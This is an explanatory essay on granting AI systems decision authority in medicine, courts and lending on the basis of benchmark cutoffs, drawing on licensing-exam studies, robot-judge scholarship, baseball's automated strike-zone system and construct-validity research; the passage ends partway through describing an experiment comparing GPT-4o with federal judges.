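# Granting AI Systems Institutional Roles on a Single Benchmark Cutoff

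## Benchmarks, cutoffs and decision-making roles

Professional examinations help decide which people may practice medicine or sit as judges. AI systems now pass many of these examinations, and legislators, hospitals, courts and lenders must decide whether a system with a high enough test score should hold such a role. The system would then make decisions that bind patients, litigants or borrowers, rather than only advise a doctor or a judge.

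In September 2026 Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, gave fourteen AI models 1,273 questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination. All fourteen exceeded 60%, the passing score for people on these questions. The best two answered 94.7% correctly, compared with 87% for human experts, and the weakest, a small model that Meta released in 2024, answered 67.5% correctly. Six months earlier, according to Iowa Public Radio's *House bill would expand AI use in health care* (2026), state lawmakers had advanced a bill to license AI that diagnoses, treats or prescribes without human supervision. Under the Iowa Legislature's *House Study Bill 766*, a company that already holds a license could petition a state board to give its system more autonomy. It would have to submit safety data showing that the system equals or exceeds "performance benchmarks for a human". The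 clause doesn't specify a test or a score, but an exam result of 94.7% against 87% would be a natural candidate. A board that accepted it would be giving an AI system permission to treat patients on the basis of a test result.

### From a score to a cutoff

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare or judge AI systems. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), a critique of AI evaluation, starts from a frequently cited definition by Raji and colleagues (2021) that has the same two parts, one or more datasets and a metric. The dataset contains the questions and an answer key. The metric converts a system's answers into a result, which is usually a single number (the score), as *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) notes.

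A score depends on the scoring rule as well as on the answers. Juvekar, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Court-Ready?*, gave language models the preliminary exam that recruits judges for Delhi's lower courts. It has 200 multiple-choice questions. A right answer earns one point and a wrong answer costs a quarter of a point:

score = right answers − 0.25 × wrong answers

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 182.5 over several years of exam papers, while the top human scorers averaged 162.7. A candidate who answered every question, with 186 right and 14 wrong, would score 182.5, or 186 without the penalty for wrong answers.

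A cutoff, which testing specialists call a "cut score", is the score at or above which a system passes. ETS's *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement* describes cut scores as points that determine whether a score is sufficient for some purpose. The test itself doesn't supply that purpose, so somebody has to choose the cutoff. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's results, the choice greatly changes how many models pass, even though the models' answers stay the same. All fourteen pass with a cutoff of 60%, ten pass at 87% (the level of the human experts), and three pass at 94%.

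In a glossary from the National Academies Press, scores at or above a cut score are interpreted differently from scores below it. Under the definition in an Ohio University glossary, people may also act on them differently. They do so when a cutoff determines which systems get a decision-making role. Two systems a tenth of a point apart can fall on opposite sides of that cutoff, so one gets power over cases and the other gets none.

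People often use the word "benchmark" to cover several things at once. *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo's essay on why machine-learning researchers and policy researchers misunderstand each other about testing, lists four: a distribution of tasks, a scoring rule, a public comparison and sometimes a decision threshold. It is important to keep the threshold separate because it requires the level of the score to mean something, whereas a comparison only requires the test to rank systems correctly. If a test is ten points too easy for every system, the ranking doesn't change, but a system that falls up to ten points short of the intended standard will pass.

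### Advice and decision

In advisory use, the system makes a recommendation and a person decides. Decision authority is the power to settle a case so that the outcome binds someone unless it is overturned.

The Iowa bill draws a similar line but adds a category in the middle. Its "advisory AI" produces options, possible diagnoses or risk estimates, and a clinician or user reviews each suggestion before deciding whether to act. Its "fully autonomous AI" may diagnose, treat, triage or prescribe with nobody supervising the individual case. The middle category, "supervised autonomous AI", carries out its own treatment plan while a licensed human keeps the ability to intervene. If a doctor ignores an advisory system, no treatment follows, whereas a supervised autonomous system's plan goes ahead unless the supervisor steps in. By the definition above, the supervised system therefore already has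 decision authority, though a human can take it back in any given case.

An AI system can make decisions in practice even if its vendor calls it advisory. A nurse in a crowded emergency department who accepts every suggestion from a triage program, for example, has handed the decision over to it. The Iowa drafters seem to have had this in mind, since they would also require a license for an advisory system when it deals with critical and urgent conditions and people rely on it in place of independent clinical judgment.

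Lawmakers have begun to grant AI decision authority in medicine. Utah has passed a law that allows AI to prescribe some drugs, according to Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) discusses a bill in the US Congress that would let AI prescribe without human sign-off.

Here is how the terms apply in court judging, medical triage and credit approval. The triage and credit figures are hypothetical.

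| | Court judging | Medical triage | Credit approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 200 questions from the Delhi preliminary exam, with a penalty for wrong answers | 500 written patient descriptions, each with the urgency level that senior nurses chose | 10,000 past loans, each with a record of whether the borrower repaid |
| Score | 182.5 points | The system matches the nurses on 91% of patients | Given one borrower who defaulted and one who repaid, the system rates the defaulter as riskier 78% of the time |
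| Cutoff | 162.7 points, if the average of the top human scorers were the standard | 90% | 75% |
| Advisory use | The system drafts a ruling and a judge decides whether to sign it | The system suggests an urgency level and a nurse assigns one | The system estimates the risk and a loan officer approves or refuses |
| Decision authority | The system's ruling binds both parties unless a higher court reverses it | The system places the patient in the queue | The system refuses the loan, and the refusal stands unless the applicant gets it reversed |

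### The cutoff for the system and the cutoff for the case

The credit example involves two cutoffs that are easy to confuse. The lender applies the 75% cutoff in the table once, to decide whether to admit the system. The admitted system then estimates the probability of default for each of thousands of applicants, and the lender refuses anyone whose estimate is above a second cutoff, say 8%.

The lender's refusal line and the admission cutoff can change independently. The score in the table depends only on how the system ranks borrowers from safest to riskiest. If the lender tightens its refusal line from 8% to 5%, it refuses more applicants, but the system's score stays at 78%. If the lender instead raises the admission cutoff to 80%, the system loses the role although none of its estimates have changed. Under some other scoring rules, the score does depend on the refusal line. A benchmark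 that counts correct approvals and refusals has no definite score until someone sets that line, because moving it changes which decisions are correct.

Courts and hospitals also have both kinds of cutoff. In many civil cases, a judge finds for the claimant if the claim is more likely true than not, which is a cutoff for cases. The pass mark on a judicial exam is a cutoff for who may decide them. In triage, a hospital may send every patient above some level of estimated risk straight to a doctor, and that level is separate from the test score that would qualify a system to estimate the risk. Lenders, courts and hospitals can argue at length about the cutoff for cases, and about who suffers when it is wrong, without addressing whether an AI system should apply it, which depends on the admission cutoff.

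### Necessary and sufficient conditions

An admission cutoff can work as a necessary condition for a role. A system below the cutoff is then rejected, while one that meets it still faces any other checks the institution has. The cutoff can also work as a sufficient condition, which means that any system that meets it gets the role regardless of other checks.

Institutions are used to cutoffs that are necessary but not sufficient. Candidates who pass Delhi's preliminary paper must still go through the later stages of selection before anyone is appointed. Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel have proposed a licensing scheme for medical AI that works the same way. As Bergman described it to Penn LDI, a system would first have to score at or above the human median on all three steps of the US licensing exam, and would then work under supervision before receiving a limited license. Good data would also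 not be sufficient under Iowa's clause, which would entitle the company to petition but does not oblige the board to agree.

A pass mark can combine several conditions that must all be met. To pass Korea's medical licensing exam under the rules that *KorMedMCQA-V* (2026) applies to AI models, a candidate needs at least 60% overall and at least 40% in each session. The study had 281 usable questions from the 2022 exam, 20 of them from the opening session. A model that got 7 of those 20 right and answered everything else correctly would score 95% overall but fail, because it scored only 35% in the opening session.

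The much stronger claim that a cutoff is sufficient is the one in dispute. People who have seen systems pass exams have often declined to make it. Yan's *How a robot passed China's medical licensing exam* describes Xiaoyi, which the company iFlyTek developed with Tsinghua University. In 2017 it scored 456 out of 600 on the exam, where the pass mark was 360, after barely reaching 100 in a practice run. Its developers said it was not quite ready for solo practice. Eight years later, although a model had scored well above the top human scorers on the Delhi paper, Juvekar and colleagues recommended that AI support lawyers and that humans oversee any action that carries legal responsibility. A commentary from Penn LDI goes further, stating that "passing a board-style exam is no longer a meaningful benchmark", because a model may excel at test questions and still invent facts, flatter its users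 or vary unpredictably in real settings.

The difference between a necessary and a sufficient cutoff is clearest in who bears the consequences of errors. A false pass is a system that clears the cutoff but is unfit for the role, and a false fail is a fit system that falls below it. If the cutoff is only necessary, later checks may still catch a false pass, but if it is sufficient, the unfit system gets the role. Koyejo points out that a team that misreads a benchmark while building a model mostly wastes its own training time. When an unready system clears a cutoff and reaches users, the consequences fall on people who had no part in the measurement.

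An institution can also make a cutoff sufficient without anyone arguing that it should be. This happens when the institution has no other check, or treats its other checks as formalities, whatever its policy calls the cutoff.

### The inference in six premises

Somebody who moves from "this system reached the cutoff" to "this system may decide" relies on six further claims, usually without spelling them out.

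1. The score measures the competence the role needs. Testing specialists call the quality that a test aims to measure its construct. If the construct is sound legal judgment, then points on the Delhi paper have to reflect sound legal judgment.
2. That competence carries over to real use. A system that sorts written patient descriptions by urgency also has to sort the patients who come through the door.
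3. The cutoff is in the right place. Systems at or above it are good enough for the role, and the institution can live with the false passes and false fails that remain.
4. One number holds all that matters. Anything else the role demands, such as equal treatment of borrowers or the ability to give reasons, either shows up in the score or matters too little to stand in the way.
5. The score stays informative once the role depends on it. Developers who want the role for their systems will work to raise the score, and a high score has to mean the same afterwards as it did before.
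6. Competence gives a right to decide. A system that decides well enough may, for that reason, bind people who never agreed to have it decide.

If all six hold, a system that scores at or above the cutoff may have decision authority.

The argument needs all six premises to be true, so strong support for one cannot make up for weak support for another. If each premise independently has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all six are true is only about 53%. The premises also need different kinds of support. Experiments can show whether a score tracks legal judgment, carries over to a courtroom, and remains valid when developers try to raise it. Setting the cutoff requires both evidence and a view about which errors are worse. Deciding whether a competent system has any right to bind people requires moral and political argument.

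A cutoff used only to exclude systems needs far less justification than one that grants a role. The institution has to believe that a low score is good evidence of unfitness, which requires only weaker versions of the claims about measurement, carry-over and placement. It need not believe that one number captures everything, or that competence confers authority. Developers who train toward the test also do less damage here, since their training may get a poor system past the cutoff but is no reason to admit one that still falls below it.

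## The case for a cutoff: matching the average human

Judges, nurses and loan officers make mistakes, and institutions still let them make decisions. If an AI system makes no more mistakes than they do and costs less, rejecting it holds it to a standard that the people in the role don't meet. *Chief Justice Robots* (Volokh, 2019) makes this argument for courts. It is a thought experiment about what should follow if a program could write a good legal brief, which none could at the time.

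### Volokh's test

Volokh starts from the principle that a program should be judged by its output rather than its method. He thinks a program that diagnoses illness reliably enough is worth using whether or not anyone calls it intelligent, and that the same is true of a program that writes sound judicial opinions. He imagines one program that applies legal rules its programmers gave it, and another that generates millions of possible opinions and screens them against precedent, which is nothing like how a judge works. He would prefer the second if expert readers found its opinions more faithful to the rules. He still wants written opinions, because a program has no character or oath of office that might lead people to trust an unexplained ruling.

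He proposes testing whether the opinions are good enough with a contest called the Modified John Henry Test, after the railroad worker in American folklore who raced a steam drill. The program and, say, ten average performers do the same ten tasks. A panel of ten experts grades the work without knowing which work was the program's. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average performer.

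The cutoff here is a human result on the same tasks, not a fixed number such as 60%. This protects against a test that is too easy, because the human scores rise too. But ten tasks are too few to separate an average performer from a slightly worse one. Suppose the panel accepts the average judge's opinion in 70% of cases and would accept a weaker program's in 60%. Over ten cases, the panel would still accept seven or more of the weaker program's opinions about 38% of the time. Over a hundred cases, it would accept seventy or more only 2% to 3% of the time. Volokh offers ten as an example, so a longer test can fix this.

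Volokh chooses the average performer because that is whom the institution would otherwise employ. John Henry beat the steam drill, but the railroad couldn't hire a whole crew of workers as good as he was. The choice makes most sense when people can't pick who decides their case. A litigant assigned a judge at random can expect one of average quality, so a program of the same quality leaves the litigant's prospects about the same. The average has to come from the right group, so Volokh would compare a program being considered for the Supreme Court with experienced appellate judges, not with trial judges. He also notes that a program should match people on how serious its mistakes are as well as on how many it makes, since an interpreter who turns "I didn't do it" into "I did it" does more harm than one who chooses a clumsy word.

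The relevant alternative may also be a person who uses the program. For legal briefs, Volokh suggests comparing the program's unedited drafts with drafts that a human lawyer has edited, and dropping the editor only when the panel can't measure a difference. This test can be much harder to pass than a comparison with unaided people. A triage program might equal the average nurse, while a nurse using the program does better than either alone.

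Many legal questions have no answer key, so Volokh would judge answers to them by persuasiveness. He reasons that a panel member persuaded by an opinion has concluded that its result is correct. The program would write the best opinion it could for each possible outcome and issue the one it estimated readers would find most persuasive. To test fact-finding, he would have contestants watch recorded testimony from cases in which the organizers know who lied, perhaps because decisive evidence turned up later, and score them on how often they found the truth.

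A program that passed would start by drafting opinions for a judge to edit and sign. If judges almost never had to revise the drafts, and the program also passed the blind test, the court could promote it to making the decisions, much as a law firm promotes an associate to partner. Supervisors would then stop checking each piece of work and rely on one overall evaluation. So even Volokh's program would have a work record as well as a score before it decided cases, although the record means little if judges sign drafts without reading them. He suggests trying the program early on in arbitration, since the parties can consent to it, and he accepts that replacing most American judges would require constitutional change.

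Volokh's main condition is security, which a test of opinion quality doesn't measure. Somebody might alter the program's code, or litigants might discover that certain irrelevant words make it rule their way. People bribe and threaten human judges too, but one program could decide a large share of a country's cases, so the gain from corrupting it would be far larger. He proposes auditing the code and regularly checking for bias with pairs of cases that differ only in a witness's race or sex. He would also rerun the contest about every three years as new programs appear. Letting the public run the program would help outsiders find bias, but it would also let a rich litigant try thousands of versions of an argument until one triggered a glitch. Volokh considers these problems serious but not a reason to rule out machine judges, though he allows that public refusal to accept such judges might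 be reason enough.

### Why publish the cutoff in advance

If an institution publishes its pass mark before making Volokh's comparison, instead of comparing privately and announcing only the verdict, developers know what they have to achieve and a rejected developer can check whether the institution followed its own rule. The cutoff is also cheap to apply. A blind contest with expert graders is expensive, but one run can serve many clients, as Volokh points out for brief-writing software.

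A published cutoff also limits incumbents' power to keep competitors out. Volokh expects lawyers to resist software that threatens their jobs, and notes that their control of state bars lets them suppress competition. If a board of doctors can reject a triage program for lacking "clinical judgment," it never has to say how much would be enough. If the board has published a cutoff of 90%, it must either admit a program that scores 91% or publicly change the rule. Incumbents can still lobby over the cutoff, but they must do so before they know which system it will exclude.

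A cutoff makes it predictable which systems will be admitted, but it doesn't guarantee that their decisions will be predictable. A system could get 90% of test questions right and still change its answer when someone rewords the facts. Kieffaber's *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism* treats predictable decisions as the main reason to want a machine judge. Kieffaber imagines a new country in 2030 whose judge is a language model. Citizens can describe a planned action and learn whether it is legal, and the model will rule the same way if they go ahead and are prosecuted. Kieffaber assumes that the model works and has far surpassed the median federal judge, and doesn't address how a country would find that out.

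Psychologists have been comparing formulas with professional judgment for about seventy years. Paul Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) reviewed studies that compared professionals' forecasts with those of a simple formula that used recorded facts to predict the same outcomes. The formula usually did as well or better. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 such studies and found formulas about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas were substantially better in a third to nearly half of the studies, depending on the analysis, while professionals were substantially better in only 6% to 16%.

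This is good evidence against assuming that an experienced person must predict better than a rule. It applies best to forecasts that later events confirm or refute, such as whether a patient relapses or a borrower defaults, and much less to judgments about what a contract means. Meehl also saw that a formula can miss a rare but decisive fact. If a formula predicts that a man will go to the movies tonight, someone who knows that he has just broken his leg should overrule it. An average over 136 studies doesn't show how well a particular AI system predicts, so that system still needs its own comparison with people.

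### Showing that a machine judge is more accurate

Hasday (2025), in *Accuracy and the Robot Judge*, describes three possible paths to proving that a machine judges more accurately than a person. The comparison path is to measure both against the same standard. The process path is to argue from how the machine reaches its decisions. The consensus path applies when everyone with a stake already agrees that the machine is more accurate.

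A comparison requires an agreed objective, a way to measure success, and evidence that the machine does better by that measure. Bail hearings seem well suited to this. The judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial in jail, and in most of the United States the main grounds for jail are the risk that the defendant will flee or endanger others. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg et al., 2018) compared an algorithm with judges in New York City. According to the figures Hasday quotes, the algorithm could cut crime by 14.4% to 24.7% while jailing the same share of defendants, or jail 18.5% to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. The ranges are wide because nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released.

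Hasday finds that critics dispute every part of this comparison. Some consider ending racial disparities as important as preventing flight and danger. The American Civil Liberties Union of New Jersey accepted that the state's algorithm had drastically reduced the jail population without harming public safety, but still objected that it had not reduced racial bias in detention. The measures are also open to question, because a missed court date counts as flight even if the defendant was ill, had no child care or forgot. Arrests depend on where the police patrol as well as on who commits crimes, so people from heavily policed neighborhoods look more dangerous than they are.

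There is contrary evidence on accuracy too. Dressel and Farid (2018) found that COMPAS, a widely used commercial program for predicting reoffending, was no more accurate than people with little or no criminal justice expertise. This doesn't refute the New York result, because Kleinberg and colleagues built a different program, but it does mean that a court can't take the success of one algorithm as evidence for another.

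Hasday also rejects Volokh's contest. Suppose a park bans vehicles and an ingenious opinion holds that a father pushing a stroller has broken the rule. A reader who was certain the opinion's conclusion was wrong might become much less sure but still disagree, while a one-line opinion that reaches the right result wouldn't change the reader's view at all. Hasday concludes that the more persuasive opinion isn't always the correct one. But Volokh defines persuasion as getting the reader to agree, not as shifting the reader's beliefs, so the ingenious opinion fails his test and the one-line opinion passes. Hasday's stronger objection is that people often disagree about who the experts are. Volokh would let elected officials serve as the panel for politically charged courts, but then passing depends on which officials are in power.

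Hasday would use a higher court instead of a panel to judge accuracy. If a program and human judges received cases at random, whichever the higher court reversed less often would count as more accurate. His example is the US Board of Immigration Appeals, which had 23 judges who would each have to decide about 1,304 appeals a year, roughly five per working day. In 2005 a federal appeals court reported that it had reversed the board, in whole or in part, in 40% of cases over the previous year. A program might well do better. This method uses real cases and a standard that the legal system already accepts, but it can't be used to qualify a program in advance, because the program has to decide cases before it has a reversal rate.

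The process path relies on the Condorcet jury theorem. If three judges each have a 70% chance of being right, and they err independently, a majority of them is right 78.4% of the time. With nine judges the figure is about 90%. A program could predict how every judge in a district would rule and issue the majority's decision, which should be right more often than one judge drawn at random. The gain depends on predicting the judges well, and it disappears if they tend to make the same mistakes.

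"Majority" can be defined in more than one way, and someone has to choose a definition before the program can be said to follow the majority. In Hasday's example, two judges would each grant a motion with a probability of two-thirds, and a third would certainly deny it. Counting each judge's more likely vote gives two to one for granting, but a judge drawn at random from the three would deny the motion five times out of nine.

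### The robot umpire

Consensus is the most convincing of Hasday's routes, and he finds only one example, in professional baseball. When a batter doesn't swing, the umpire calls the pitch a strike if it passed through the strike zone, an area over home plate, and a ball if it didn't. A fast pitch reaches the plate in less than half a second, and human umpires get about 8% of these calls wrong. Automated systems track the pitch to within a fraction of an inch. The commissioner of Major League Baseball has said that these systems are more accurate than human umpires, opponents of robot umpires concede it, and the league already uses the systems to grade its umpires.

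Hasday gives a formula for when such a consensus can form. Out of every 100 decisions, let A be the number with a clear answer and B the number on which well-informed people would still disagree after studying all the evidence. Let C be the share of clear decisions that people get wrong, and D the share that the machine gets wrong. A consensus can form if

A × (C − D) > B

The formula assumes the worst case for the machine, in which the machine is wrong and the human is right on every disputed decision. If the machine still makes fewer errors overall, nobody has grounds to deny that it is more accurate. In Hasday's example, there are 95 clear pitches and 5 disputed ones. The human misjudges 8% of the clear pitches and the machine misjudges none, so the machine avoids 7.6 errors on those pitches, more than the 5 it is assumed to make on the disputed ones.

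The condition is hard to meet. With the same error rates, it fails once more than about 7 pitches in 100 are open to dispute. If 30 of every 100 court cases were open to dispute, human judges would have to get more than 43% of the clear cases wrong before a perfect machine could meet it. Courts see an unusually high share of disputed cases because lawyers choose which cases are worth bringing, whereas an umpire has to call every pitch the batter lets go by.

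Even in baseball, a machine that tracked the ball precisely couldn't be scored for accuracy until people decided which pitches should be strikes. Under the rulebook, a pitch is a strike if any part of the ball crosses any part of a three-dimensional zone. That includes pitches that clip the bottom of the zone at the front of the plate, or the top of it at the back, but umpires usually call these balls, and players and fans expect them to. When the machine applied the rule literally in the top minor league, it called strikes that nobody thought were strikes. The league changed the machine's zone to a flat, two-dimensional one, contrary to its own rulebook. It was still debating pitches at the corners of the zone, which batters can hardly hit, and this was one reason it held off using the system in major-league games in 2025.

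The system the league adopted for 2026 is much narrower than a robot umpire. According to ESPN's *2026 MLB ABS challenge system tracker* (2026), human umpires still make the calls, and each team starts the game with two challenges. Only the batter, pitcher or catcher can challenge, and the machine's ruling replaces the umpire's. A team loses a challenge only if the machine upholds the umpire's call. Hasday, who described the plan before the league adopted it, expected this rule to lead teams to challenge clear mistakes and leave debatable pitches to the umpire. He suggests that courts could copy it by letting a losing party appeal to a machine, with that party paying the other side's legal fees if the machine agreed with the judge.

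The system made its major-league debut on March 25. It overturned 94 calls in the first 47 games, and Passan (2026) reported in *MLB 2026* a general consensus that it made the game better. Some of the calls were badly wrong, but others were off by millimeters, so teams were challenging more than obvious errors. A few of those pitches may have been within the tracking system's own margin of error, but the machine's call was still final.

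*Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (Blum, 2026) reports that over the whole season, the machine overturned 54% of the calls that teams challenged. Players challenge the calls they think are wrong, so this figure is not the umpires' error rate on all calls. Some players are also better at spotting wrong calls. In a part-season count, catchers won 59.4% of their challenges, batters 47.4% and pitchers 34.8% (Baseball Reference, *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis*, 2026). Batters did better in the postseason than in the regular season (Associated Press, *Hitters are winning more challenges in postseason, teams are challenging more overall*, 2026).

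The machine decides very few pitches. Three weeks into the season, CBS Sports' *How the ABS experiment has worked so far in the majors* reported that players had challenged 2.6% of ball and strike calls and that 54% of those challenges had succeeded, so the machine was changing about 1.4% of calls. If umpires still miss about 8%, more than four-fifths of their mistakes stand. Although everyone agreed that the machine was more accurate, the league gave it authority only over calls that a player disputes.

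A single accuracy figure is unusually easy to trust in baseball, for three reasons. Once people have settled the shape of the strike zone, they agree on the right call for nearly every pitch. They can also check a call within seconds, whereas a lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. And one wrong call rarely gives a team more than a small advantage in a game, while a triage error can kill a patient. Low stakes also make it easier to experiment, and the league spent years testing the machine in the minor leagues before using it to overturn major-league calls.

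## What a benchmark score measures

People can use a tracking system to check directly whether a baseball pitch crossed the strike zone, but they can't observe sound legal judgment or clinical skill that way. So an examiner collects behavior that should depend on the quality, such as answers to 200 questions, and infers the quality from the result. The first of the six premises is that this inference works.

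### Validity belongs to a use of a score

Psychologists developed the idea of construct validity to justify tests of qualities they couldn't observe, such as intelligence or anxiety. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, is the classic account. It describes such a quality, or construct, as having a network of expected relationships with other qualities and with things people can observe. If an exam measures sound legal judgment, for example, experienced judges should outscore law students, and scores shouldn't depend much on how fast a candidate reads. Testing each expectation provides evidence for or against interpreting the score as legal judgment.

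*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025) quotes Cronbach and Meehl's conclusion that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." An exam can therefore be called valid only for a particular inference. The Delhi exam might be good evidence that a candidate knows Indian procedural law but poor evidence that the candidate can tell which of two witnesses is lying.

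Samuel Messick extended the idea in his chapter "Validity" (1989), which the Center for Assessment's *Living in a Post Validity World* (2021) treats as a dividing line in the field's history. Messick treated all evidence about a score, including the consequences of using it, as evidence about construct validity. On this view, a test can fail in two main ways. It can leave out part of the construct, as when a set of written patient descriptions never includes someone who insists they are fine but looks gray. It can also reward something outside the construct, as when a system picks the right urgency level by recognizing how nurses phrase serious cases.

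Michael Kane later turned validation into a practical procedure. The person who wants to use a score writes out every step between the score and the decision, then examines the weakest step most closely. The steps typically run from the answers to a score, from the score to expected performance on other questions of the same kind, from there to performance in real work, and from that to a decision. The six premises form a chain of this kind.

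### Reliability and prediction

Reliability is the degree to which a test gives the same result when someone repeats it. A test can be perfectly reliable and still measure the wrong thing. In the other direction, an unreliable test can't predict anything well, because random error hides whatever the scores do measure. In the standard theory of testing,

correlation between test and outcome ≤ √(reliability of the test × reliability of the outcome measure)

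If a test has a reliability of 0.64 and the outcome is measured without error, the test's correlation with the outcome can't exceed 0.8, the square root of 0.64. Even a test with a reliability of 1 can be unrelated to the outcome.

Predictive validity is the degree to which scores forecast a later result that people care about. Robert Lissitz and Karen Samuelsen, who objected in 2007 to treating all validity as construct validity, thought predictive validity could be enough for some uses. The credit example supports them, since a lender who can predict defaults needs no theory of creditworthiness. But no later event settles what a contract means, so a claim that a system has sound legal judgment depends much more on construct validity.

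Salaudeen and colleagues base their framework for AI on a similar distinction. They separate claims about things that can be measured directly, which they call criteria, from claims about abstract qualities such as reasoning. Their main example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The same GPQA score can be good evidence for a narrow claim but weak evidence for a broad one. To claim that a system answers such questions accurately, a developer has to show that GPQA covers the subjects properly and that the result holds for other questions. To claim that the system would answer scientific questions in general, the developer also needs a correlation with some outside standard, such as real graduate exams. To claim that it has a general ability to reason, the developer must also show that GPQA scores correlate with other measures of reasoning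 and don't mostly reflect memorized facts.

They also want the standard of evidence to rise with the potential harm. A claim about reasoning in medical triage would need independent replication, while a claim about puzzle games could rest on much weaker evidence.

### How well designers validate AI benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed language model benchmarks to see how well their designers handled these problems. The review began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences, and a keyword search narrowed these to 2,189. A language model then screened out irrelevant articles, leaving 522. Twenty-nine experts reviewed these, kept 445, and recorded how each one defined its target, chose its tasks, scored the answers and interpreted the results. A second reviewer independently assessed 46 articles, and the two reviewers agreed only moderately (0.52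 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so the review's percentages are approximate.

Nearly every article had at least one weakness. About 78% defined what they were trying to measure, but 48% of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. 12% of the benchmarks drew only on datasets that were easy to get, and another 27% did so in part. Only 16% of the articles used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models, so readers of the rest can't tell whether a two-point lead is more than luck. Just 53% offered any evidence of construct validity, meaning evidence that the benchmark measures what its designers say it does.

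Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers define the quality they want to measure, keep unrelated difficulties out of the test, choose questions that represent the whole task, and state the limits of any reused data. Designers should also check whether models saw the questions during training, report uncertainty, study the errors, and explain why the score is evidence of that quality. Bean and colleagues apply these recommendations to GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school math problems. They judge it generally valid as a test of grade-school math, but find it unclear whether it also measures "logical reasoning". Models also do noticeably worse on new questions of the same kind, probably because the original questions had leaked into their training data.

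The review covered conference papers, so it provides little evidence about tests that companies release themselves or that appear in specialist medical and legal journals. A licensing board could also commission a better test, but it would have to validate the test itself, since it couldn't assume that the designers of an existing benchmark had done so.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) tries to estimate abilities statistically. If many imperfect benchmarks all draw on mathematical reasoning, their scores should share a pattern, which a statistical model can separate from each benchmark's errors. Psychologists have long done this with human test results. Larger AI models tend to do better on almost everything, though, so the main "ability" that the psychologists' method extracts largely reflects their size. Computer scientists have methods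 for predicting scores from size, but these ignore measurement error and fit the quirks of particular benchmarks.

Kearns combined the two approaches in a model where a system's size affects its abilities, and its abilities affect its scores with some error. On data from a public leaderboard, the model fit the results better than the psychologists' method and predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than the computer scientists' method. But it can only estimate abilities that the benchmarks in the collection test. If none of them requires a system to question a witness, no analysis of the scores will show whether it can.

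### Ranking systems and certifying them

Koyejo calls a benchmark a compass when developers use it to compare systems, and a certificate when someone uses it to justify trusting a system at a particular level of performance. Evaluators of public programs call these uses formative and summative evaluation, terms Michael Scriven introduced in 1967. Formative evaluation helps improve a program during development, and summative evaluation judges whether the finished program works.

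Koyejo's main evidence comes from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs that researchers used for years to compare image-recognition systems. In 2019 Recht and colleagues built a new test set for the same task and ran existing systems on it. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the ranking hardly changed. Developers who had used the old test to choose between systems had therefore mostly chosen correctly, even though its scores overstated how accurate those systems would be on the new photographs.

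With a cutoff of 75%, systems that scored 88%, 80% and 76% would all pass. If each lost 12 points on a new test, their ranking would stay the same, but only the first would pass. A benchmark's long record of ranking systems correctly is therefore no evidence that a score above the cutoff means what the institution thinks it means.

Rankings can change when some developers train toward the test more than others. The ImageNet result involved one kind of change, a new and harder set of photographs, and Koyejo doesn't claim that rankings always stay the same.

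Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *More than Marketing?*, interviewed 19 people who worked with AI in research, product development or policy. All of them used benchmarks to compare models. A low score could stop a model from reaching users, but a high score didn't guarantee release. One interviewee called a very bad result a "hammer blow" to a project. One developer got nervous when colleagues wanted to launch a product because of a benchmark result, and another had never seen a benchmark decide whether a product launched. For academic researchers, though, a higher score could be enough to get a paper published.

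Interviewees responsible for what happened after release usually treated a good benchmark score as necessary but not sufficient. The study can't show how common this practice is, because the interviewees were few, all in the United States, and partly recruited through one another.

### Two experiments with AI judges

Judging court cases is the hardest of the running examples to score, because people disagree about what a good judge does. Two experiments by Posner and Saran comparing AI models with American federal judges illustrate this difficulty clearly.

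The first, *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026), gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal that 31 federal judges had decided in an earlier study by Spamann and Klöhn. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had convicted a military officer of aiding crimes by supporting the army that committed them. The appeal depended on whether prosecutors had to prove that he had specifically directed his aid toward those crimes.

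The researchers varied the precedent and the defendant's character. Some participants received a precedent that supported the conviction, and others received one that supported reversing it. The defendant either regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation or ridiculed the tribunal. The precedent was legally relevant, but the defendant's character supposedly wasn't. Posner and Saran ran each of the four versions 25 times.

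GPT-4o generally followed the precedent and paid little attention to the defendant's character. It differed most from the judges when the precedent supported conviction but the defendant was sympathetic. GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, compared with about 91% of law students and 40% of judges. The judges never mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. This result has some weaknesses. The 31 judges were spread over four versions, so each group was small. GPT-4o read summaries of the trial judgment and the precedent because the originals were too long for it. The precedent was only persuasive, so a judge could lawfully decline to follow it.

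The second experiment used a more ordinary case, which Klerman and Spamann had given to 61 federal judges. A woman was severely injured in a car accident while her friend was driving. Her damages for pain and similar losses came to $750,000. Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000, but Nebraska law had no cap. The judge only had to decide which state's law applied.

Some judges received a version set in a Wyoming court, where a fixed rule applies the law of the place of the accident. Others received a version set in South Dakota, where a flexible standard applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state where both people lived at the time of the accident. In every version, the accident happened in one of the two states and both people lived in the other, so the rule and the standard always pointed to different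 states' laws. The researchers also varied which party was more sympathetic, which made eight versions.

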